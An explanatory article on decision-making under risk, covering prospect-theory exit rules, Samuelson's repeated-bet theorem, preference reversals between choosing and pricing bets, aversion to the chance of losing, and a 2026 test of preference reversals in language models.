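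Guilmant and colleagues disprove this with a game of two gambles, in which a round can lose at most $3 and gain at most $1, whose only optimal strategy never settles into a repeating pattern. If a round can lose at most $2 and gain at most $1, there is always an optimal strategy that eventually either sticks to one gamble or alternates between two. They also prove that a computer can find the optimal strategy whenever there is only one. It is not known whether a computer can always find one when there are several and a round can gain more than $1. These complications matter little to a real investor, who can get as close as they like to the lowest possible risk with a strategy that sticks to one profitable gamble above some level of wealth.

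Most casino visitors have no fixed target and don't want to play forever, so they have to decide when to leave. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles*, model a gambler who can repeat an unfair $1 bet and quit at any time. The gambler judges the result by cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's theory of choice, in which people measure gains and losses from where they started, mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, and give small probabilities too much weight.

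Hu and Zhou prove that it may make sense for such a gambler, given their own preferences, to enter a game that loses money on average. By choosing when to quit, the gambler can turn a series of nearly even bets into a small chance of a large win and a large chance of a modest loss. The extra weight they give to the small chance can make this attractive. If the odds are bad enough, the gambler stays out. A gambler with the same preferences quits after smaller losses in an unfair game than in a fair one.

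The best exit rule depends on how far the gambler's winnings have fallen from their peak. The gambler continues if the drop is small and leaves if it is large. In between, they toss a coin with suitably chosen odds, because under this theory choosing at random between two exit points can be better than using either one alone.

To find which results an exit rule can produce, Hu and Zhou use the ratio q/p from the gambler's-ruin formula. If S is the gambler's total gain, the quantity (q/p)^S stays the same on average from one bet to the next, even though S itself tends to fall. This gives a short way to check the 0.003% figure. A gambler who bets $1 on red and stops at $100 up or $100 down must have a chance P of success for which

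P × (10/9)^100 + (1 − P) × (10/9)^−100 = 1

and the solution is again about one in 37,650.

The model assumes that the gambler chooses an exit rule before starting and keeps to it. This is a strong assumption, because someone who weighs probabilities in this way will often want to change the plan once they start to win or lose.

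## One coin toss or a hundred: does a single attempt change the right choice?

When the odds are favourable, a gambler with a fixed target does better with many small bets than with one large one. This does not necessarily apply to repeating a bet without making it smaller. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) recalls offering some lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because the $100 loss would hurt more than the $200 gain would please, but offered to take a hundred such bets.

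The colleague expected the law of averages to make a hundred tosses a near-certain gain. A series of a hundred tosses loses money only if 33 or fewer of them win, which happens in about one series in 2,300.

| Bet | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 toss, $200 or −$100 | $50 | $150 | 50% | −$100 |
| 2 tosses | $100 | $212 | 25% | −$200 |
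| 100 tosses | $5,000 | $1,500 | 0.04% | −$10,000 |
| 100 tosses, $2 or −$1 | $50 | $15 | 0.04% | −$100 |

The law of large numbers applies to the average gain per toss, which settles near $50 as the number of tosses grows. The total gain becomes more spread out. A hundred tosses are safer than one only because the expected total gain grows faster than the spread, as the expected loss did at roulette.

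Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for the bet in the last row of the table. Splitting one bet into a hundred small ones keeps the average gain at $50 and cuts the spread to a tenth. Similarly, an insurance company's owners become safer if more owners share the same ships, but not if the company just insures more ships.

### Samuelson's theorem

Samuelson proved that if a person who maximises expected utility would refuse a bet at every level of wealth that a series of such bets could reach, they must also refuse the series. For a hundred tosses, the condition has to hold from $9,900 below the colleague's present wealth to $19,800 above it, since those are the extremes after 99 tosses. The proof works back from the last toss:

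1. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, the colleague is at a level of wealth where they would refuse another. Adding the 100th toss therefore lowers expected utility.
2. Since this is true for every result of the first 99 tosses, it is also true on average. A series of 100 has a lower expected utility than a series of 99.
3. By the same reasoning, 99 tosses are worse than 98, and 98 are worse than 97.
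4. Continuing down to zero, a hundred tosses are worse than none.

The colleague doesn't need to be able to stop partway for this to work, because step 2 compares whole packages.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, cites a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin that someone who maximises expected utility and refuses the single toss at every level of wealth should also refuse an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000. This consequence is strange, but the condition of refusing at every level of wealth seems harmless. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, suggests that readers ask themselves whether they would change their mind about the toss if they had paid $20,000 more off a mortgage, and most people probably wouldn't.

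Suppose the last $100 the person owns is worth 1 unit of utility. They refuse the toss, so the next $200 must be worth less than 1. Each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before it, so the second half of that $200 is worth less than 0.5. Someone $200 richer also refuses, so the following $200 is worth less than 0.5, the $200 after that less than 0.25, and so on. All the money they could ever win is worth less than 2, while losing $200 would lower their utility by at least 2, so they should refuse an even chance of losing $200 however large the prize.

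Stefánsson reports that some economists conclude from this that refusing the single toss is irrational, since the hundred tosses are, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put it, "so attractive that no sane person would reject" them. Others, including Rabin, think the theorem counts against expected utility. Samuelson claimed only that the colleague's two answers are inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the toss throughout the range.

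### When the condition fails

The colleague's answers can fit expected utility if they would accept the toss at some other levels of wealth. Suppose a dollar above present wealth is worth 1 and a dollar below it is worth 2.5. One toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250, or −25, so they refuse. Two tosses have an expected utility of

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = +25

so they accept. The condition fails because this person refuses the single toss only when their wealth is within about $33 of its present level.

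The utility function in the example has a sharp bend, or kink. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, credits counterexamples of this type to Tversky and Bar-Hillel and to Nielsen. Samuelson had anticipated the idea in a footnote but thought it a quibble, because giving the person a dollar would move them off the kink. In this example it would take $34. It is hard to see why a person's utility should bend at exactly the amount they own today, unless the bend moves with their wealth. If it does, their utility no longer depends only on final wealth.

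Another possible explanation is that people become less cautious as they get richer. Samuelson suggested that this might make a long series acceptable, but Whelan finds that it usually has the opposite effect. Take a person whose utility is −1 divided by their wealth. They accept one toss if they have more than $400, but need about $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. Someone with $410 should therefore accept one toss and refuse two, the reverse of what the colleague wanted. Whelan proves the result for bets that are small relative to wealth, and calculations for larger bets show the same pattern.

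### Coming out ahead

The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that what happens over many plays is a poor guide to a choice made once. Wulff, Hills and Hertwig (2015), in *How short- and long-run aspirations impact search and choice*, give the example of a gamble that costs $5 and pays $100 one time in ten, for an average gain of $5. A person who plays it a hundred times has about a 94% chance of coming out ahead, but a person who plays once has a 90% chance of losing $5, and that chance would be the same if the prize were $100,000. On Lopes's view, a person with one attempt can reasonably care about the chance of coming out ahead.

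In *When time is of the essence*, Lopes (1996) defends rules based on probability for people with an aspiration level, a result they hope to reach, which works much like a target. In *Between Hope and Fear*, Lopes says that this level depends on the person's immediate needs and opportunities, and that some people care more about avoiding bad outcomes and others more about achieving good ones. Lopes thought the colleague's pair of answers "eminently sensible".

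They are sensible for someone who values money dollar for dollar and puts an extra value of k dollars on not ending up with a loss. Refusing every bet is then worth k. The other options are worth

- one toss: 50 + 0.50k
- two tosses: 100 + 0.75k
- a hundred tosses: 5,000 + 0.9996k

The colleague should refuse one toss if k is more than $100, refuse two if k is more than $400, and accept a hundred unless k is more than about $11 million. Samuelson reports that the colleague refused two tosses, so all three answers are consistent with any k between $400 and about $11 million. They are also consistent with expected utility, because a person already $200 ahead would accept the next toss.

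This defence needs a fixed aspiration level. Always picking whichever of two options is more likely to turn out better causes problems, as Samuelson had already shown. First, this rule would accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars against a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people could afford. Second, it can produce circular choices. Suppose X has a 51% chance of gaining $10 and otherwise loses $1,000, Y pays nothing, and Z has a 51% chance of losing $10 and otherwise gains $1,000. X beats Y 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 51% of the time. But Z beats X unless X gains $10 and Z loses $10, so Z wins 74% of the time.

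Tversky and Bar-Hillel (1983), in *Risk*, defended expected utility against Lopes and gave a psychological explanation for the colleague's answers. As in prospect theory, people judge results relative to a reference point. They tend to be cautious about gains and to take risks to avoid losses, so shifting that point can reverse a preference even though the possible final sums are the same. If this happened at lunch, it explains the colleague's answers without justifying them.

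### Why the odds matter to someone who draws once

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce posed an older version of the puzzle in 1878. A person must draw a single card, either from a pack of 25 red cards and 1 black or from a pack of 25 black cards and 1 red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery, so there is no second draw. Everyone would choose the first pack, which gives a 96% chance of red instead of 4%. But Peirce defined probability as the proportion of successes in a long series of similar cases, and on that definition it has no meaning for a single draw.

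Peirce saw that adding up all the risks in a person's life wouldn't help, because their number is still finite and luck may not even out. He thought the solution was to care about more than oneself. Someone who cared equally about everybody who would ever face such a choice would want them all to draw from the better pack, and a person drawing for themselves can reason the same way.

This seems to make the reason depend on the wrong thing, since a completely selfish person facing the two packs surely has just as good a reason to choose the first. The philosopher David Papineau (2008) similarly argues that a reckless person who wants money now and cares nothing for the future should still bet with the odds. He also argues that the long-run defence is circular. Even over many bets, a person who follows the odds is only very likely to do better, so the defence already assumes that we should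 prefer what is very likely. He concludes that following the probabilities is a basic principle of rationality with no further justification.

Decision theorists usually offer a different answer, called a representation theorem. It starts with rules, or axioms, for a person's preferences between gambles. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, the person must be able to rank all gambles consistently. Under a second rule, called independence, if they prefer A to B, they must also prefer a 25% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, and the same for any other chance. A more technical rule prevents any outcome from being infinitely better or worse than another. Anyone who follows these rules chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. According to HET Website's *Choice under Risk and Uncertainty*, Leonard Savage later derived the person's probabilities from their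 preferences too, so the theory no longer needed objective probabilities.

The rules don't assume that the choice is repeated, so the result applies to a single choice. They settle Peirce's puzzle: both packs offer the same two outcomes, so the right choice is the pack with the better odds of the good outcome, however much better that outcome is. They help less in choosing between a likely small reward and an unlikely large one, because that choice depends on the person's utility function, which the rules don't specify. For a single attempt, they support maximizing expected utility, but maximizing expected value only for someone who is risk-neutral.

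### Judging the package as a whole

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejected one of the standard axioms in a 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*. In Buchak's theory, a person can be cautious even if every dollar is worth the same to them. They start with the worst payoff and add each step up to the next payoff, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. Expected utility uses the chance itself as the weight. A cautious person might use its square, which makes a single toss worth

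−$100 + 0.5² × $300 = −$25

To this person, two tosses are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9, so they refuse one or two tosses and accept three or more. By this formula, a hundred are worth about $4,155 (Thoma gives $4,004.56). They refuse the single toss at every level of wealth, which meets Samuelson's condition, but they still accept the series.

They can do this because they reject step 2 of the proof. Before the first toss, they prefer a package of two tosses to a single one, because the second toss can make up for a loss on the first. After the first toss, they would rather not toss again, whether they have won or lost. Stefánsson argues that the proof depends on the principle behind step 2, and that people who think risk aversion can be rational have good reason to doubt that principle. If so, the proof can't be used to convince them that refusing the single toss is a mistake.

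A person like this has to stick to a plan, though, because after winning the first of three tosses they would want to stop. Thoma argues that this is a problem for Buchak's theory. Someone who sticks to plans should count today's toss as part of a package with every other small risk in their life, and under the theory they should show almost no caution about such a large package. By the same formula, each toss is worth about $49 when there are 10,000 of them, close to the average of $50. If the person instead treats each toss separately, their choices depend on how they happen to group their decisions, and the theory no longer describes a settled attitude to risk.

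The argument is strongest for small stakes. Suppose the same person is also offered one toss that wins $200,000 or loses $100,000. They should refuse it even if they also make 10,000 small tosses, because the small tosses do little to even out the large risk, and accepting it lowers the value of the whole package by about $21,000.

### One play against many in experiments

In experiments, people are more willing to accept favourable bets when they can play many times. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* (DeKay, Schley and colleagues, 2016) reports that Redelmeier and Tversky found acceptance rose from 43% for a single play to 63% for several. Many people still refuse repeated bets, perhaps partly because they misjudge the odds. In *Investment decisions and time horizon* (Klos, Weber and Weber, 2005), people who were asked about gambles played once, 5 times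 or 50 times correctly expected the spread of outcomes to grow with the number of plays, but overestimated the chance of an overall loss.

Other experiments test whether repetition makes people follow expected utility more closely. They use the common-ratio effect, in which people switch options when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but when both chances are divided by four, most prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u($3,000) is greater than 0.80 × u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four shows that the same person should prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. No utility function allows both preferences, so the pattern breaks the independence rule.

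DeKay and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,391 participants, who chose options to play once, 10 times or 100 times. The test of the certainty effect compared $60 for certain with an 80% chance of $100, and then a 25% chance of $60 with a 20% chance of $100. The test of the possibility effect compared a 90% chance of $50 with a 45% chance of $120, and then a 2% chance of $50 with a 1% chance of $120.

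Earlier experiments had found that both effects disappeared with repeated play. DeKay and colleagues combined their results with the earlier ones and found that the effects shrank but remained. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of choosing the option with the higher expected value when the chances were small, divided by the same odds when the chances were larger. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The last two columns give the share of participants who showed the pattern in the six new studies where each person faced both choices.

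| Effect | Odds ratio, one play | Odds ratio, many plays | Showed pattern, one play | Showed pattern, many plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 7.3 | 3.0 | 56% | 48% |
| Possibility | 10.3 | 3.8 | 61% | 47% |

On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the effects with many plays were 50–60% as large as with one.

Some participants refused the riskier option even when it was almost certain to pay more. In one study with real money, 45 people chose between a certain 6 cents on each of a hundred plays and an 80% chance of 10 cents on each. The researchers told them to expect 600 cents from the first option and about 800 from the second, with a 90% chance of getting between 730 and 860. Still, 26 of them chose the certain 600 cents.

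Repetition doesn't always make the long shot safe. A hundred plays of a 1% chance at $120 pay $120 on average, compared with $100 for a 2% chance at $50. But the long shot has a 37% chance of paying nothing, against 13% for the other option. In two of the studies, people chose the 1% chance less often when they could play many times. DeKay and colleagues suggest that repetition may weaken the effects by lowering the risk, without making people more rational.

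Wulff and colleagues studied how people choose when they have to discover the odds for themselves. They gave students in Basel pairs of options, such as a certain payoff of 3 or a 5% chance of 92. The students didn't see these numbers, but could draw sample results from each option for as long as they liked before choosing. One group then received a single draw from the chosen option, multiplied by 100, and another received the total of 100 draws. Each option had the same average payoff for both groups, but the risk differed. In this example, the risky option had a 5% chance of paying more than the certain one in the first group and a 74% chance in the second.

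The students with 100 draws took about 10.6 more samples per problem than those with one, a medium-sized difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53). They chose the option with the higher expected value 63% of the time, against 49% for the students with one draw, an odds ratio of 1.92. Finding the option that pays more often takes less searching than finding the one that pays more on average. In the researchers' simulations, reaching 80% accuracy took about 4 samples from each option for the first task and about 34 for the second.

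The extra sampling doesn't explain the whole difference in choices. Among students who had seen the rare prize, those with 100 draws chose the option with the higher average in their own samples 76% of the time, compared with 58% for those with one draw. A third group received one draw from each of their 16 chosen options. They could have considered these draws together, since good and bad luck would partly cancel out, but they sampled about as little as the students with a single draw and chose the option with the higher expected value only 51% of the time.

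## What people choose: safe bets, long shots and the prices put on them

Under expected utility theory, each person has a single ranking of gambles, so someone who would rather play one bet than another should also put a higher price on it. People's choices and prices often disagree when one bet is fairly safe and the other is a long shot. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this with pairs of bets that had nearly equal expected values.

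Each pair had a *P-bet*, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a *$-bet*, with a low chance of a large prize. In one pair, the P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $-bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Participants first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Many who had picked the P-bet put a higher price on the $-bet, a pattern researchers call *preference reversal*.

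In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates made imaginary choices between pairs of bets. Each pair had a P-bet, which offered a likely small win, and a $-bet, which offered an unlikely large one. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had picked the P-bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases they asked more for the $-bet, and 127 of the students did so every time. They didn't seem indifferent between the bets, since they rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they didn't.

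In the second experiment, 66 students stated the most they would pay to play each bet. Reversals were less common, mainly because people no longer overpriced the $-bets. Selling prices for $-bets had averaged $3.56 above expected value, while buying prices averaged a few cents below it.

In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. After a student named a selling price, a roulette wheel picked a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the counteroffer. Otherwise the student played the bet. The price affected only whether the sale happened, so students did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to them. The experimenters explained this at length and let the students reconsider every answer twice, but reversals remained common.

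Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports that 44 people, including seven casino dealers, finished at least one game with their own money. Results ranged from a loss of $82.75 to a win of $83.50.

| Participants | Price asked for | Chose the P-bet | Of these choices, priced the $-bet higher | Of the $-bet choices, priced the P-bet higher |
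|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary money | Selling | 51% | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary money | Buying | 53% | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | Selling | 57% | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, real money | Selling | 47% | 81% | 10% |

The casino figures in the table are for bets that gained money on average. The players also faced mirror-image bets that lost money on average, and could pay the dealer to take these away. In 76% of the cases where they chose the losing $-bet over the losing P-bet, they later offered to pay more to get rid of the $-bet. This helps to rule out the explanation that players asked high prices in the main result because they wanted to keep the bets and enjoy the action, since that motive would have made them pay less to escape the losing $-bets. The evidence from losing bets is weaker, though, because the researchers had to leave out 182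 of the 530 pairs, mostly ones where players had treated one of the two bets as good.

Careless mistakes would produce some reversals, but they don't fit these results well. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which everyone truly prefers one bet of each pair but sometimes gives the wrong answer, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let p be the chance that someone truly prefers the P-bet. To fit the first experiment, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. It would have to be 0.315 and 0.270 to fit the other two laboratory experiments. However, the model assumes that pricing mistakes are equally likely whichever bet the person prefers, and some later theories drop this assumption.

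Reversals can be costly. Suppose someone would rather play the P-bet, but prices it at $4 and the $-bet at $7. An experimenter who owns both bets can then do the following:

1. Sell them the $-bet for $7.
2. Let them swap it for the P-bet, which they prefer.
3. Buy the P-bet back for $4.

The person has now lost $3 and holds no bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students who had played for real money and urged them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

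Economists were suspicious, and David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), the pair expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to make reversals vanish, or at least become much rarer. The reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott concluded that the data, taken at face value, suggest that people don't optimise anything even in the simplest choices. Later evidence supports a milder conclusion, because people are fairly consistent when they only choose between bets and don't have to price them.

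### Why the long shot gets the higher price

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. In the example, the correct adjustment is only 5 cents for the P-bet, from $4 to $3.95, but about $12 for the $-bet. Someone who adjusts half as far as they should will price the P-bet at about $3.98 and the $-bet at $9.97. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, because they can compare the two prizes and the two chances directly.

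One student defended a price by saying that it was less than half the prize, and had to be reminded that the chance of winning was only 7 in 36. Across the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment, the larger the $-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more people priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55). The ratio of prizes had no relation to which bet they chose. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss and 34% when it had the smaller one, but the losses made no difference to their prices. The usual summary, that prices follow payoffs and choices follow probabilities, is therefore a little too simple. The chances of winning varied too little in this experiment to show what effect they had.

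In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also found that preference reversals happen mainly because people overprice bets with a low chance of a high payoff. They explained this by scale compatibility, meaning that people give payoffs more weight when they have to answer with a sum of money. If they are right, the bias should extend well beyond gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that a used-car buyer making a counteroffer might rely too much on the seller's asking price and too little on the car's condition.

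Alternatively, people may price the bets accurately but have circular preferences. Someone might prefer the $-bet to a certain $5, a certain $5 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. They would then truthfully price the $-bet above $5 and the P-bet below $5. Tversky and colleagues attributed only about 5–10% of reversals to such cycles. Loomes and Pogrebna are cautious about that estimate, partly because an experiment that offers only a few fixed sums can miss the range of sums where a particular person's preferences are circular.

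Random variation in people's answers can also make cycles look systematic. In an example from Loomes and Pogrebna, a group of people choose each bet half the time and value both at the same sum on average, but their choices vary more when the $-bet is involved. Offered a somewhat larger sum, they choose the $-bet over it 27% of the time and the P-bet over it only 7% of the time. The cycle that matches preference reversal then has a probability of

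0.27 × 0.93 × 0.50 = 12.6%

and the opposite cycle has one of 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.50, or 2.6%. The first cycle is about five times as common as the second, although nobody's underlying preferences are circular.

### Noisy prices

Noise could also explain the prices. People are often unsure what a bet is worth to them, and a $-bet gives them more room to guess high. In the example, a sensible person could ask up to $16 for the $-bet but no more than $4 for the P-bet, only 5 cents above its expected value. Loomes and Pogrebna credit this idea to MacCrimmon and Smith, who predicted that reversals would go the other way if people had to state a probability instead of a price. A later experiment found some support for this.

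Loomes and Pogrebna inferred prices from choices to find out how much of the effect is noise. In their first experiment, 101 people chose between a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40, and between each bet and guaranteed sums from £4 to £12. Each choice came up several times, mixed in with others, so that the researchers could estimate the sum at which a person would choose the bet half the time.

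People chose the P-bet over the $-bet 83% of the time. The values inferred from their choices agreed with this, typically a little over £9 for the P-bet and £7 for the $-bet. Only 10 of the 101 people strictly contradicted themselves in either direction. A risk-averse person whose utility is money raised to the power 0.7 would value these bets at about £9.00 and £7.20, which fits both figures. But when Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state prices directly, the usual reversals were strong again.

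This is good evidence that the pricing question causes most of the problem. Noise made some choices inconsistent, but people didn't favour the $-bet until they had to name a price. Someone who wants to know what a long shot is worth to them would therefore do better to compare it with a series of certain sums than to name a price straight away. The estimate also depends on the test, since different ways of measuring risk attitudes in the bomb task gave quite different exponents.

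### What people look at

If naming a price makes people give more weight to payoffs, they should probably also look at payoffs more. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, tested this by tracking the eye movements of 59 students in Cologne. One group named a selling price for each of 120 bets. The other ranked the same bets in sets of six, from most to least attractive. Both groups then chose between the bets in pairs.

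| Measure | Pricing group | Ranking group |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at payoffs for each look at a probability, when pricing or ranking | 1.42 | 0.73 |
| Rated the $-bet higher | 69% | 25% |
| Chose the $-bet | 29% | 33% |
| Of P-bet choices, rated the $-bet higher | 47% | 9% |
| Of $-bet choices, rated the P-bet higher | 5% | 46% |

Ranking halved the overall rate of contradictions, from 36% to 18%, and reversed their usual direction. The 46% in the last row applies only to the third of choices in which the ranking group took the $-bet, so it amounts to roughly 15% of all their choices. Scale compatibility explains why the usual reversals became rare, but doesn't by itself explain why a smaller bias appeared in the other direction.

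The results support a link between money questions and attention to money, but the link between attention and overpricing is weaker. Students who looked more at a $-bet tended to overprice it more, though Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the effect as modest.

A more specific theory, salience theory, holds that large differences between payoffs attract attention and so get too much weight. It predicts fewer reversals if people can see a second bet while they price the first. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel tested this with 256 people online and 64 people in an eye-tracking laboratory, and reversals were no rarer in either experiment. People in the laboratory looked at the second bet only about twice on average, and each look lowered the price they put on a $-bet by around a tenth of a Swiss franc, too little to matter.

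### The same test on language models

In May 2026, an experimenter gave a version of the test to four language models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 28 pairs of bets and 25,920 calls, with no memory carried over between them. In some calls the experimenter asked which bet the model preferred, and in others the price at which it would sell one of the bets.

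Because each answer came from a separate call, the experimenter measured how often a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would disagree. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet 90% of the time and prices it higher 40% of the time. The rate of disagreement is

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 58%

Some of this disagreement could be chance. If a model chose at random and priced at random, its choices and prices would conflict half the time, equally often in each direction. The experimenter therefore also calculated the smallest disagreement that the two percentages allow, which is the difference between them (50 percentage points in this example).

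| Measure | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning made all four models more consistent, but they still contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases, mostly in the same direction as people. Chance could explain very few of the contradictions at the highest reasoning settings. The models did much better on eight check pairs in which one bet was simply better than the other, so they had some general ability to compare gambles.

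The cause is unclear. A question about prices may make a model focus on the payoffs, as it seems to do with people, or the models may have learned the pattern from published research on preference reversal. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would contradict itself within a single conversation, where it could see its earlier answers. Someone who uses a model to choose between a safe option and a long shot could ask it both to choose and to value each option, and look more closely if the answers disagree.

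### The overall chance of losing

In the second of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, people's choices depended on possible losses. There is also evidence that people care about the overall chance of losing anything at all, however small the loss. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, asked 141 students to choose between two gambles, each with four equally likely results in euros:

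- −45, +0.50, +1 and +52
- −40, −1, −0.50 and +56

Most of the students (68.8%) chose the first gamble, which loses money one time in four, over the second, which loses three times in four. They did so even though the second is worth more on average (€3.63 against €2.13) and has a smaller worst loss, a larger best gain and slightly less spread.

To check that the chance of losing was responsible, Zeisberger changed the middle amounts so that both gambles lost equally often. When both lost three times in four, 41.8% of the students chose the first gamble, and when both lost once in four, 51.1% did. These changes also cut the second gamble's advantage in expected value from €1.50 to about 63 cents. If the students had cared only about the average, more of them should have chosen the first gamble than in the original, but fewer did.

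The same preference appeared when people chose repeatedly, and when they decided how much to invest. In one experiment, people whose gamble lost money in one round out of four ended up investing 68% of their money in it. Those whose gamble lost in three rounds out of four invested 38%, although its average return was over four times as high. Mistaken beliefs explain part of this difference. Asked later how much they would have had after investing everything for 25 rounds, people typically answered 24.5 francs for the first gamble and 23 for the second, while the correct averages were 22 and 29.9.

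Zeisberger cites earlier evidence from Payne and others, who studied one-shot choices. Many of their studies used gambles with five possible results, which are hard to evaluate, so people may have counted the gains and losses as a shortcut. Levy and Levy found the preference in 2009 with real stakes of up to $1,500 and among fund managers and financial analysts, so small stakes don't explain it. But a 2015 study by Diecidue and colleagues found no aversion to the chance of losing when people stated the certain sum a gamble was worth to them. This may be preference reversal again, if naming a sum of money draws attention away from probabilities.

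### A formula with an aspiration level

Zeisberger explains these choices with Diecidue and Van De Ven's formula, which puts an extra value on reaching a target. In this case the target is to avoid a loss:

V = the sum of p × v(x) + a × P(gain) − b × P(loss)

In this formula, p is the probability of each result and v(x) is its value. P(gain) and P(loss) are the overall chances of finishing ahead and behind. The number a is the extra value a person puts on any gain, and b is the extra value they subtract for any loss. When a and b are both zero, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

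Suppose a person values money euro for euro. Zeisberger's first gamble is then worth 2.125 + 0.75a − 0.25b, and the second is worth 3.625 + 0.25a − 0.75b. The first is better if

0.5 × (a + b) > 1.5

so a and b need to add up to only a little more than €3. In the two altered versions the chances of losing are equal, so a and b cancel out and the person should choose the second gamble. About half of the students did not. The formula therefore explains why the preference changed, but not why so many people still chose the gamble with the lower average.

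The same formula explains why people often choose P-bets. In the pair with prizes of $4 and $16, the P-bet wins 99% of the time and the $-bet 33%, while their expected values differ by a cent. Anyone who puts some extra value on winning should choose the P-bet. But they should also price it higher, because a single formula ranks the bets the same way for choices and prices. To explain reversals, the formula needs an addition, such as weights that change when people have to name a sum of money.

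Lopes and Oden proposed a related theory in 1999, in which people consider the chance of reaching an aspiration level separately from the rest of the gamble. The level doesn't have to be zero. Zeisberger mentions a study of New York cab drivers who seemed to aim for a fixed income each day. For a driver who is $50 short of that income, a $20 fare counts as a failure, just as a small loss does for the students.

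### Why larger prizes usually have lower chances

Pairs of this kind also occur outside experiments. In *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Pleskac and Hertwig collected real payoffs and probabilities from several areas of life and found that larger payoffs came with lower probabilities in all of them.

| Area | Data | Relation between payoff and probability |
|---|---|---|
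| Roulette | All 155 possible bets | Close to the fair-bet formula |
| Horse racing | 34,443 bets in Britain, 1985–1995 | Close to the fair-bet formula |
| Life insurance | One university's 2010 premiums, by age group | Close to the fair-bet formula |
| Cattle breeding | 136 Holstein bulls in a 2012 catalogue | Correlation of −0.39 |
| Journal publishing | 285 psychology and psychiatry journals | Correlation of −0.26 |

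For the three kinds of money bet, the explanation is competition between buyers and sellers. Buyers want a high payoff and a good chance at a low price, and sellers want the reverse, which pushes bets towards being fair. If a bet costs l when it loses and brings a profit of g when it wins, it is fair when p × g = (1 − p) × l, which gives

p = l / (l + g)

A winning $1 bet on a single roulette number brings a profit of $35, so the formula puts the chance of winning at 1/36, or 2.8%. The true chance is slightly lower, at 1/38, or 2.6%, because the casino keeps a margin. The formula's average error was half a percentage point at roulette, 1.7 points in life insurance and 4 points in horse racing. The formula is also a quick way to check whether a bet is worth taking. A bet that risks $20 for a profit of $80 gains money on average only if the chance of winning is above 20%.

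If two fair bets cost the same, the one that pays out ten times as much is a tenth as likely to win, so the break-even rule gives no preference between them. The same is true of roulette bets, despite the casino's margin. A bet on a single number pays back 18 times as much as a bet on red if it wins, but is 18 times less likely to win. A player who has decided to make one of these bets can't use expected value to choose between them, so the choice depends on their attitude to risk or on how much money they need.

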